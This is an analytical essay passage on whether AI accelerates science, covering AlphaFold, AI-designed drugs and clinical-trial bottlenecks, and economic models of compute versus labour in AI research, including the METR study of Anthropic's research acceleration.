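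Researchers have used longer simulations to study subjects such as how channels in nerve cells open and how proteins clump together in Alzheimer's disease. Carnegie Mellon University counts more than 440 papers from the Anton machines that the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center has offered to researchers since 2010. But the formulas for the forces are approximations, and Shaw and colleagues left open how accurate they remain over such long simulated times.

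### AlphaFold

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape without simulating how it folds. John Jumper, who led the project, previously worked at D. E. Shaw Research, according to The Next Platform. His team trained a neural network on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over five decades, mostly with X-rays.

AlphaFold also compares a protein with its relatives in other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often comes with a compensating mutation in the other, so positions that change together are probably close to each other. The network combines these clues with patterns from the known structures to calculate a position for each atom. In a 2020 test on unpublished structures, its typical error along the protein's backbone was about 0.1 nanometres, less than the width of a carbon atom.

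AlphaFold's final training took about 11 days on 128 TPU cores, which was small compared with the training of large AI systems even then. As with weather forecasting, data and method seem to have mattered more than the newest hardware. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had to measure first.

Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* quotes DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, who called AlphaFold "a billion years of PhD time done in one year". DeepMind has published about 200 million predicted structures, so the figure amounts to five years of laboratory work for each. But laboratories would never have measured most of them, so it greatly overstates the time saved on research that people would actually have done.

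AlphaFold usually predicts one likely shape for a protein, whereas molecular dynamics can show how the protein moves between shapes and how quickly. AlphaFold is also less reliable for flexible regions and for proteins with few known relatives. A later version predicts how drug molecules attach to proteins. None of these methods can show whether blocking a protein will make a patient better.

### From target to approval

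Drug developers choose a target, usually a protein involved in a disease, then look for a molecule that acts on it. They test the best candidate in cells and animals, and then in people. According to *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026), the whole process can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion.

The trial figures below come from AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), which credits them to the US drug regulator, the FDA. The discovery time comes from Insilico Medicine (2026), a company that designs drugs with AI.

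| Stage | Purpose | Typical duration | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early discovery | Find a candidate molecule | 2.5 to 4 years | Not given |
| Phase 1 | Test safety and dose in 20 to 100 people | Several months | 70% |
| Phase 2 | Look for benefits in up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | 33% |
| Phase 3 | Confirm benefits and safety in 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | 25 to 30% |

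Multiplying the three pass rates gives 6 to 7%, so about one in every 14 to 17 drugs that enter trials gets through all three phases. Industry surveys usually find a higher pass rate in Phase 3 and a lower one in Phase 1, but a similar overall rate. The remaining years go to animal tests, preparing and staffing trials, and regulatory review.

Suppose a drug takes 15 years to develop, including four years of discovery. If discovery became instant and nothing else changed, the drug would take 11 years, a speedup of 15/11, or about 1.4, by Amdahl's law. If discovery normally took 2.5 of the 15 years, the speedup would be 1.2. Insilico Medicine says it typically needs 12 to 18 months for discovery, which already achieves most of the possible saving.

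Choosing better drugs could matter more than finding them faster. If AI doubled the Phase 2 pass rate to 66% and left the other rates unchanged, the same number of candidates would produce twice as many approved drugs, though each would still take just as long to develop.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

As of October 2026, the FDA had not approved any drug discovered or designed by AI. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis treatment from the Japanese company Takeda. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that the decision is due in mid-March 2027. In a direct comparison, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients within 16 weeks, compared with 14% for a rival drug that works the same way.

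People disagree about whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug. Nimbus, which discovered it, used both machine learning and physics-based simulations. The drug may be a better example of what computing in general can do for drug design than of what AI can do.

The label fits Insilico's rentosertib better, because AI helped to choose the target as well as design the molecule. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years of diagnosis. In a Phase 2a trial with 71 patients, those on the highest once-daily dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more after 12 weeks than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. That is promising, but the patients were split among four groups, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety. Side effects included diarrhoea and abnormal liver function (AJMC,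 2024).

Insilico identified the target at the end of 2019 and began testing the drug in people about two years later. It announced a Phase 3 trial in July 2026 and hopes for approval in September 2030, according to *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026). Approval would then come almost 11 years after the target was identified. The company's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that after discovery "you're moving with the speed of traffic". If finding the candidate took 18 months, making that step instant would speed up the whole project by a factor of only about 1.2.

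Other AI drugs have failed. Verge Genomics used AI to find a treatment for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug didn't get beyond an early trial. Bilodeau reports that AI drugs have passed Phase 1 more often than conventional ones, though this advantage might not last in later phases. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, so passing it is weak evidence that AI chooses better targets.

### The case that experiments and institutions set the pace

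Blekhman, a biologist, argues that AI speeds up the parts of biomedical research that were rarely the bottleneck. Getting a grant takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award. Researchers also have to breed mice, recruit patients and wait for ethics approval. If reading papers and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project's time, doing them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%.

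In rentosertib's trials, recruiting patients takes longer than treating them. Each of the 71 patients in the Phase 2a trial took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks, but the trial lasted from April 2023 to August 2024, according to *Preliminary Phase 2a readout for a novel drug*. If all the patients had started on the same day, treatment would have ended within three months. For Phase 3, Insilico plans to spend roughly 26 months enrolling 320 patients and to treat each one for 52 weeks.

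The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and argue that AI could slow science down. They point out that the number of papers published per year rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but several measures of progress have stayed flat or fallen. Researchers can read only so much, and many more AI-assisted papers could make original ideas easier to miss. Errors are another concern, since mistakes in machine learning had already affected more than 600 papers across 30 fields.

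Their evidence shows that more papers don't guarantee more progress, but it is much weaker evidence that the extra papers cause the slowdown. It also comes mostly from academic research, whereas drug companies lose a lot of money when a trial fails and so have a strong reason to check promising results. Still, a similar problem could arise if AI generates candidate drugs faster than anyone can test them. Laboratories would then test a smaller share of the candidates, and the method for ranking them would matter more.

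### The case for fewer and faster experiments

If Anyone Builds It, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, takes the opposite view, using general relativity as an example of how careful reasoning can find answers in old observations. They argue that careful thinkers didn't need to wait until 1919, when astronomers first confirmed Einstein's prediction about starlight bending around the sun, because his theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit.

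In 1911, Einstein predicted only half the correct bending of light, so an accurate measurement then would have counted against him. He corrected the figure by 1915 without new measurements, which supports the argument. But relativity follows from a few principles, while a drug may interact with thousands of proteins, many of them poorly understood.

Drug discovery also provides some evidence that computing can reduce laboratory work. Insilico's software chose the target for its drug rentosertib from existing data on diseased tissue, and the company says it makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules per project. AlphaFold has replaced many laboratory measurements. So far, though, computing has mostly reduced the work done before human trials.

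Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in a 2024 essay that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He thought trials were slow largely because most drugs don't work very well. The statistics support this, because the number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to

1 / (size of the drug's effect)²

If a drug works twice as well, a trial needs a quarter as many patients to detect its effect. If rentosertib's trial needed 80 patients instead of 320, recruitment at the same rate would take about 6.5 months instead of 26. The time saved, about 19.5 months, would be longer than an entire 18-month discovery process.

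The need to detect side effects limits how small a trial can be. If a side effect affects one person in 100, there is a 4% chance that nobody in a group of 320 will have it, but a 45% chance in a group of 80. A smaller trial would also still need the year of treatment, unless researchers found an early measurement that reliably predicted the later benefit.

Covid vaccines are the best evidence that institutions can move faster. In 2020, Pfizer and BioNTech went from the virus's published genome to emergency authorisation in 11 months, and enrolled more than 40,000 people in under four months. But the companies had years of earlier vaccine research and far more public support than most trials get. Infections were also common, so the results came quickly. Insilico took a smaller shortcut by skipping Phase 2b in China and going straight to Phase 3, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks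 First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. This saves time but leaves more uncertainty to resolve in the larger trial.

### Automated laboratories

Faster laboratories could shorten the rounds of design and testing that precede human trials. Blekhman describes a San Francisco start-up, Capable, which says it can go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. A project with 30 rounds of testing would take 2.5 years at one round per month, but a month at one per day.

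AI does only one of the six parts of Capable's process. The company built its own animal facility, got its test procedures approved in advance and kept vets on standby, and it is now hiring engineers to add robots. Blekhman concludes that the speedup came from reorganising the laboratory rather than from AI. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that they expect intelligent researchers to find and remove bottlenecks. Both points seem right, but a side effect that takes six months to appear won't show up in a result after 24 hours.

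### Research as a set of tasks

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) offers a way to estimate how much the slow tasks matter. He treats research as many tasks and calculates overall progress as a kind of average of their outputs. With an ordinary average, improving a single task could raise overall progress without limit. Jones mostly uses the harmonic mean, which gives much more weight to the slowest tasks. If two equally important tasks both start with an output of 1 and one becomes infinitely productive, the harmonic mean only doubles.

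About a third of research spending goes on equipment, materials and buildings, and two-thirds on people. Let ρ (rho) be the share of today's human tasks that people still do after AI has taken over the rest. If machines were infinitely good at everything else, the maximum speedup would be

1 / (2ρ/3)²

| Human tasks AI takes over | Maximum speedup |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
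| 90% | 225 |

In the first row, Amdahl's law alone would give 1.5. The other factor of 1.5 comes from spending the money saved on machine tasks on human tasks. If AI could improve only half of the non-human tasks, because the rest depended on things like microscopes and chemicals, the limit would be 1.44. However intelligent AI is, a tenfold speedup requires it to take over a little more than half of the human tasks.

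Jones supports the harmonic mean with estimates from hundreds of scientific fields, but those estimates come from differences between researchers, not machines. He also argues that enormous improvements in single tasks have rarely transformed a whole field, citing AlphaFold's effect on drug design as an example. Molecular dynamics fits this pattern, since simulations became 100 million times longer but the number of new drugs did not rise nearly as much.

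Like Amdahl's law, the model assumes a fixed list of tasks, so its limits may be too low if AI can replace slow tasks with quicker ones. But for drug trials, the limit of 2.25 may be too high, because it assumes that extra money speeds up whatever people still have to do. More money could open more trial sites and speed up recruitment, but it couldn't shorten 52 weeks of treatment.

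## AI research: whether experiments or researchers set the pace

Experiments in AI research are programs, mostly ones that train and test neural networks, so researchers don't have to recruit patients or breed mice. These programs run on the same kinds of chip as the AI systems that increasingly help with the research. A chip shortage can therefore limit both how many AI systems a company can use as researchers and how many of their proposed experiments it can run.

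Extra chips don't always shorten an experiment. Training adjusts a network's weights in a long series of small updates, each starting from the result of the last. If a run needs 100,000 updates and each takes five seconds, the run lasts almost six days. A company can shorten each update by dividing it among more chips, but only until the chips spend most of their time exchanging results. After that, more chips just let the company run more experiments at once.

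### Interviews with five researchers

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five people who had worked at leading AI companies. They imagined a company that replaced each employee with 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which would give it 900 times as much research labour. In the scenario, the company kept its normal supply of chips and got enough extra ones to run the copies, so only its experiments could run short of computing power.

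Most of the five said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already waiting in a queue. The five guessed that AI progress would be between 2 and 20 times faster, but stressed how uncertain they were. By Amdahl's law, those guesses imply that between 5% and 50% of the work would not speed up at all.

The researchers disagreed about how much more progress better thinking could produce with the same chips. Small experiments should benefit most, because most of their cost is in writing the code. But some methods work only at large scale. One researcher cited training on human feedback, which helped GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. Another thought that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest and that AI might choose more of them. A third argued that good researchers already choose well and that noisy results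 limit further improvement.

The interviewers spoke to only five people, whom they found through their own contacts. Forethought thinks the interviewees' views best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress.

### A formula with two inputs

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with this production function:

Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is computing power for experiments and L is research labour, human or artificial. All three equal 1 today. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of computing power, and r describes how well one input can replace the other. When r is 1, Y is an ordinary weighted average, so enough labour can make up for any shortage of computing power. When r is −1, Y is the harmonic mean that Jones used for research tasks. As r approaches 0 with a = 0.5, Y approaches the square root of K × L.

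If r is negative, L^r shrinks towards zero as L grows. With K fixed at 1, only the first term is left, and Y approaches a^(1/r). For a = 0.5 and r = −0.2, this is 0.5^(−5), or 32. Even an unlimited number of perfect researchers could then make progress only 32 times faster.

| r | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Labour × 100,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
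| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No limit |

The interviewees' guesses of 2 to 20 for a 900-fold increase in labour correspond to values of r from −1 to about −0.07, which covers most of the disputed range.

The cap applies only while the supply of chips stays fixed. If AI does all the research and a company doubles its chips, it can double both K and L, which doubles Y whatever the value of r.

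### Davidson's case for a late bottleneck

The argument over r concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems keep improving AI software without new hardware. The speed explosion, by contrast, needs better chips in every round. Epoch AI had argued that a lack of chips would soon stop a software explosion. It took its value of r, −0.4, from a study of US manufacturing, and that value gives a cap of 5.7.

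Tom Davidson disagrees in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Economists' estimates of r for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, but they usually come from data in which the ratio of labour to equipment varied about twofold, so applying them to a thousandfold increase in labour means extrapolating far beyond the data. They also describe the effect of hiring more workers, whereas AI researchers could become more capable and think faster too. In a survey Davidson cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if all their colleagues were as good as the best one rather than the median one.

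Estimates of r also tend to be closer to zero over longer periods. Charles Jones, who co-wrote *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, has suggested that companies eventually find new ways of working that suit whichever input is plentiful. This can take a factory years, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might do it in days or weeks. In the extreme, they could work through a neural network's arithmetic in their heads instead of running it, so thought can replace experiments in principle. But the AI researchers also run on chips, and doing the arithmetic that way would take far more computing than running the experiment.

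A more practical argument is that if software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic could reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that better software doesn't increase their number. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips for ten years, so researchers could run fewer and fewer such experiments, yet software progress didn't slow down. This is good evidence against a strict need for large experiments, but weaker evidence against a milder bottleneck, because companies also hired many more researchers over those years, which may have made up for part of the loss.

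Davidson also finds a cap below 10 implausible, because unlimited labour could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every piece of code. It would also be enough for one route to better AI to avoid the bottleneck. He concludes that r is most likely between −0.2 and 0, a judgement based on conversations with AI researchers, not all of whom agree. The lowest estimate in Forethought's interviews was a guess that 900 times as much labour would only double the pace, which implies a cap close to 2.

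With r between −0.2 and 0, Davidson expects chips to have little effect on the early stages of an intelligence explosion. The table supports this for a tenfold increase in labour, where r values of −0.2 and 0 give 2.8 and 3.2. For a thousandfold increase they give 10 and 32, so the chip bottleneck could matter somewhat earlier than he suggests.

Davidson puts the chance of a software explosion at 10 to 40%. He defines one as a gain of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) within a year, without new hardware. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that pace, a 100,000-fold gain takes 11 years, so an explosion requires progress to average 11 times its normal speed. That speed is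 impossible if r = −0.4, and if r = −0.2 it requires more than 1,000 times today's labour, or more still if ideas get harder to find.

### The slow corporation

Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, who study the future of AI, proposed a thought experiment on this question in 2025. Three companies get the same total amount of computing. NormalCorp has a year to use it. SlowCorp has 50 times as many chips as NormalCorp but only a week, while AutomatedCorp has a fiftieth as many chips but 50 years. SlowCorp also has fewer and weaker researchers than NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp has more and better ones.

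SlowCorp would presumably make much less progress than NormalCorp, because its staff would have almost no time to think about one result before starting the next experiment. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that anyone who believes this should also expect AutomatedCorp to make much more progress than NormalCorp.

This argument has a gap, because in the production function losing labour can hurt far more than gaining it helps. Counting only the roughly 50-fold differences in time, with r = −1, a company with a fiftieth of the labour makes progress 25 times more slowly, while one with 50 times the labour doesn't quite double its pace. With r = −0.2, the slowdown is about 10-fold and the speedup about 5-fold. Someone can therefore expect SlowCorp to do terribly and AutomatedCorp to do only a little better than normal.

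The thought experiment is more persuasive as a test of r = −1 itself. That value implies that 50 years of careful work would get only twice as much out of the same computing as one year would. This seems too low, especially because AutomatedCorp could use each result to plan the next experiment.

### Estimates from company spending

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily labour and computing can replace each other, based on how much of each AI companies had bought. Their data were 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace researchers with computing should respond by buying a lot more computing per employee.

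The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures the strength of this response and equals 1/(1 − r). Above 1, r is positive and there is no cap. Below 1, r is negative and there is one. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ as the slope in

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(wage / price of computing) + constant

Their first estimate of σ was 2.58, meaning that a 10% rise in wages relative to the price of computing went with about 28% more research computing per employee. This suggests that computing and employees can easily replace each other in research.

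The second version replaced computing power with the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models that it could run. If the largest model takes ten times as much computing to train, the same research budget buys a tenth as many of these experiments. Measured this way, experiments became more expensive relative to wages. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

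The data don't show which of the two estimates is right. The companies don't publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on computing for research as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company and year. In the second estimate, this effectively assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, whereas Davidson says it fell considerably. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate could therefore be badly wrong. They also have reason to doubt the first, because if its model were correct, adding the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the result.

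*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats human labour, computing for experiments, computing for running AI researchers and computing for training as separate possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) considers only whether AI can replace human thinking and leaves experiments out of its model, so it doesn't answer the sceptics' main objection.

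### METR's study of Anthropic

By late 2026, AI was doing enough research that people looked for an effect on the pace of progress. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. Its main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number.

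According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. But AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

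Outsiders can't check the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis might have helped settle the dispute about r.

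The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed another explanation in November 2026, in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Improvement in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. Each company's progress sped up only once, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit later.

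The earlier acceleration is well documented. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for other models. METR thought that causes other than AI assistance had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Its case that AI is now the main cause depends on evidence the public can't see.

If METR is right, researchers' own work must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the study, estimates this speedup from the overall result. Because capabilities depend on both software and training compute, software progress alone would have to speed up by perhaps 2.5 to 3 times to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. With r = 0 and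 equal weights, the software speedup is the square root of the increase in labour, so labour has to increase 4- to 9-fold. Cotra raises this to about 10-fold because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a 12-fold gain.

A 12-fold increase in labour would speed up software progress by a factor of 3.5 if r is 0, 3.0 if r is −0.2 and 2.6 if r is −0.4. These are all close to Cotra's range, so even a perfectly reliable measurement at Anthropic would do little to show whether the speed-up will reach a cap. It would only count against values of r near −1, where the factor would be about 1.8.

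### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has published more about what its AI agents do than about how much faster its models improve. Its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that in October the agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours. In March the figure was 23%. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days.

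The Rundown AI reports that in August the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since records began in January 2025, but researchers also had more computing power, so agents may not be the only cause. More than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) says that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as such measures of activity, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

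Google DeepMind looked for an effect on overall progress, as METR did, but its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded in October that AI was automating parts of AI research without significantly accelerating the process as a whole. Decrypt reported that the company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google credited the new model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

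In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. His statement and the report's could both be true, though they seem to conflict. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company needs more research labour every year to keep up the same pace, and AI could supply it. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing progress since October. He gave an opinion rather than a new measurement, so the report is better evidence about the pace.

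### Why AI gets cheaper

Better chips explain only a small part of AI's progress. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on a test was falling about 13-fold a year. In one extreme case, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents per question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows by about 30% a year, and that chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year. If chips had stopped improving and everything else had stayed the same, the cost of a given score would still have fallen tenfold a year (13/1.3), rather than 13-fold. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, cheaper computing accounts for about 10% of the fall (ln 1.3 / ln 13). The rest comes mainly from smaller models that perform as well as older, larger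 ones, and from software that runs them more efficiently, though price competition may also contribute.

It is hard to decide how much of the gain from lower precision to count as hardware progress. Rubin does about ten times as many 4-bit operations per joule as the H100 does 16-bit operations, a gain of roughly 80% a year over four years. Counting all of that gain as hardware would raise hardware's share to about 23%, but the gain is useful only because developers learned to run models with 4-bit numbers.

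Shrinking transistors explain even less, because chips also improve through better design. NVIDIA's H100 does 16-bit arithmetic 47 times as fast as the P100, released six years earlier, but has only 5.2 times as many transistors (80 billion versus 15.3 billion). Each transistor therefore contributes about nine times as much arithmetic, largely because NVIDIA added circuits for multiplying matrices. Transistor density rose by about 25% a year over that period. Even if all of this had made computing cheaper, it would account for less than 9% of a 13-fold annual fall in cost. If density rose by 10% a year, as in imec's roadmap, the share would be about 4%.

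### Hardware, software and spending

The most capable models depend on how much computing a company can afford as well as on its price. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the cost of the hardware in the leading machines doubled every year, while the number of chips grew about 1.6-fold. The average cost per chip therefore rose by about 25% a year. Together with the estimate of software progress from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, this gives a rough breakdown of the growth in effective compute:

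| Source of growth | Factor per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.6 | 23% |
| More expensive chips | 1.25 | 11% |
| More computing per dollar | 1.35 | 15% |
| Better software | 2.8 | 51% |
| Total | 7.6 | 100% |

Spending (the first two rows) contributed about twice as much as the increase in computing power per dollar. At imec's projected pace, denser transistors would contribute about 5% of the total. The figures come from different periods and mostly predate the acceleration METR reported, so the software share may now be higher. Spending can't double every year indefinitely, and energy limits how efficient conventional chips can become.

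The breakdown also understates hardware's importance, because researchers found the software improvements partly by running experiments on those chips. In the production function with equal weights, 10% more computing for experiments speeds up software progress by about 5% today, whatever the value of r. If r is −0.2 and research labour grows a thousandfold, the same increase speeds it up by about 8%. With such a bottleneck, better chips would matter more to AI research once AI did most of the thinking.
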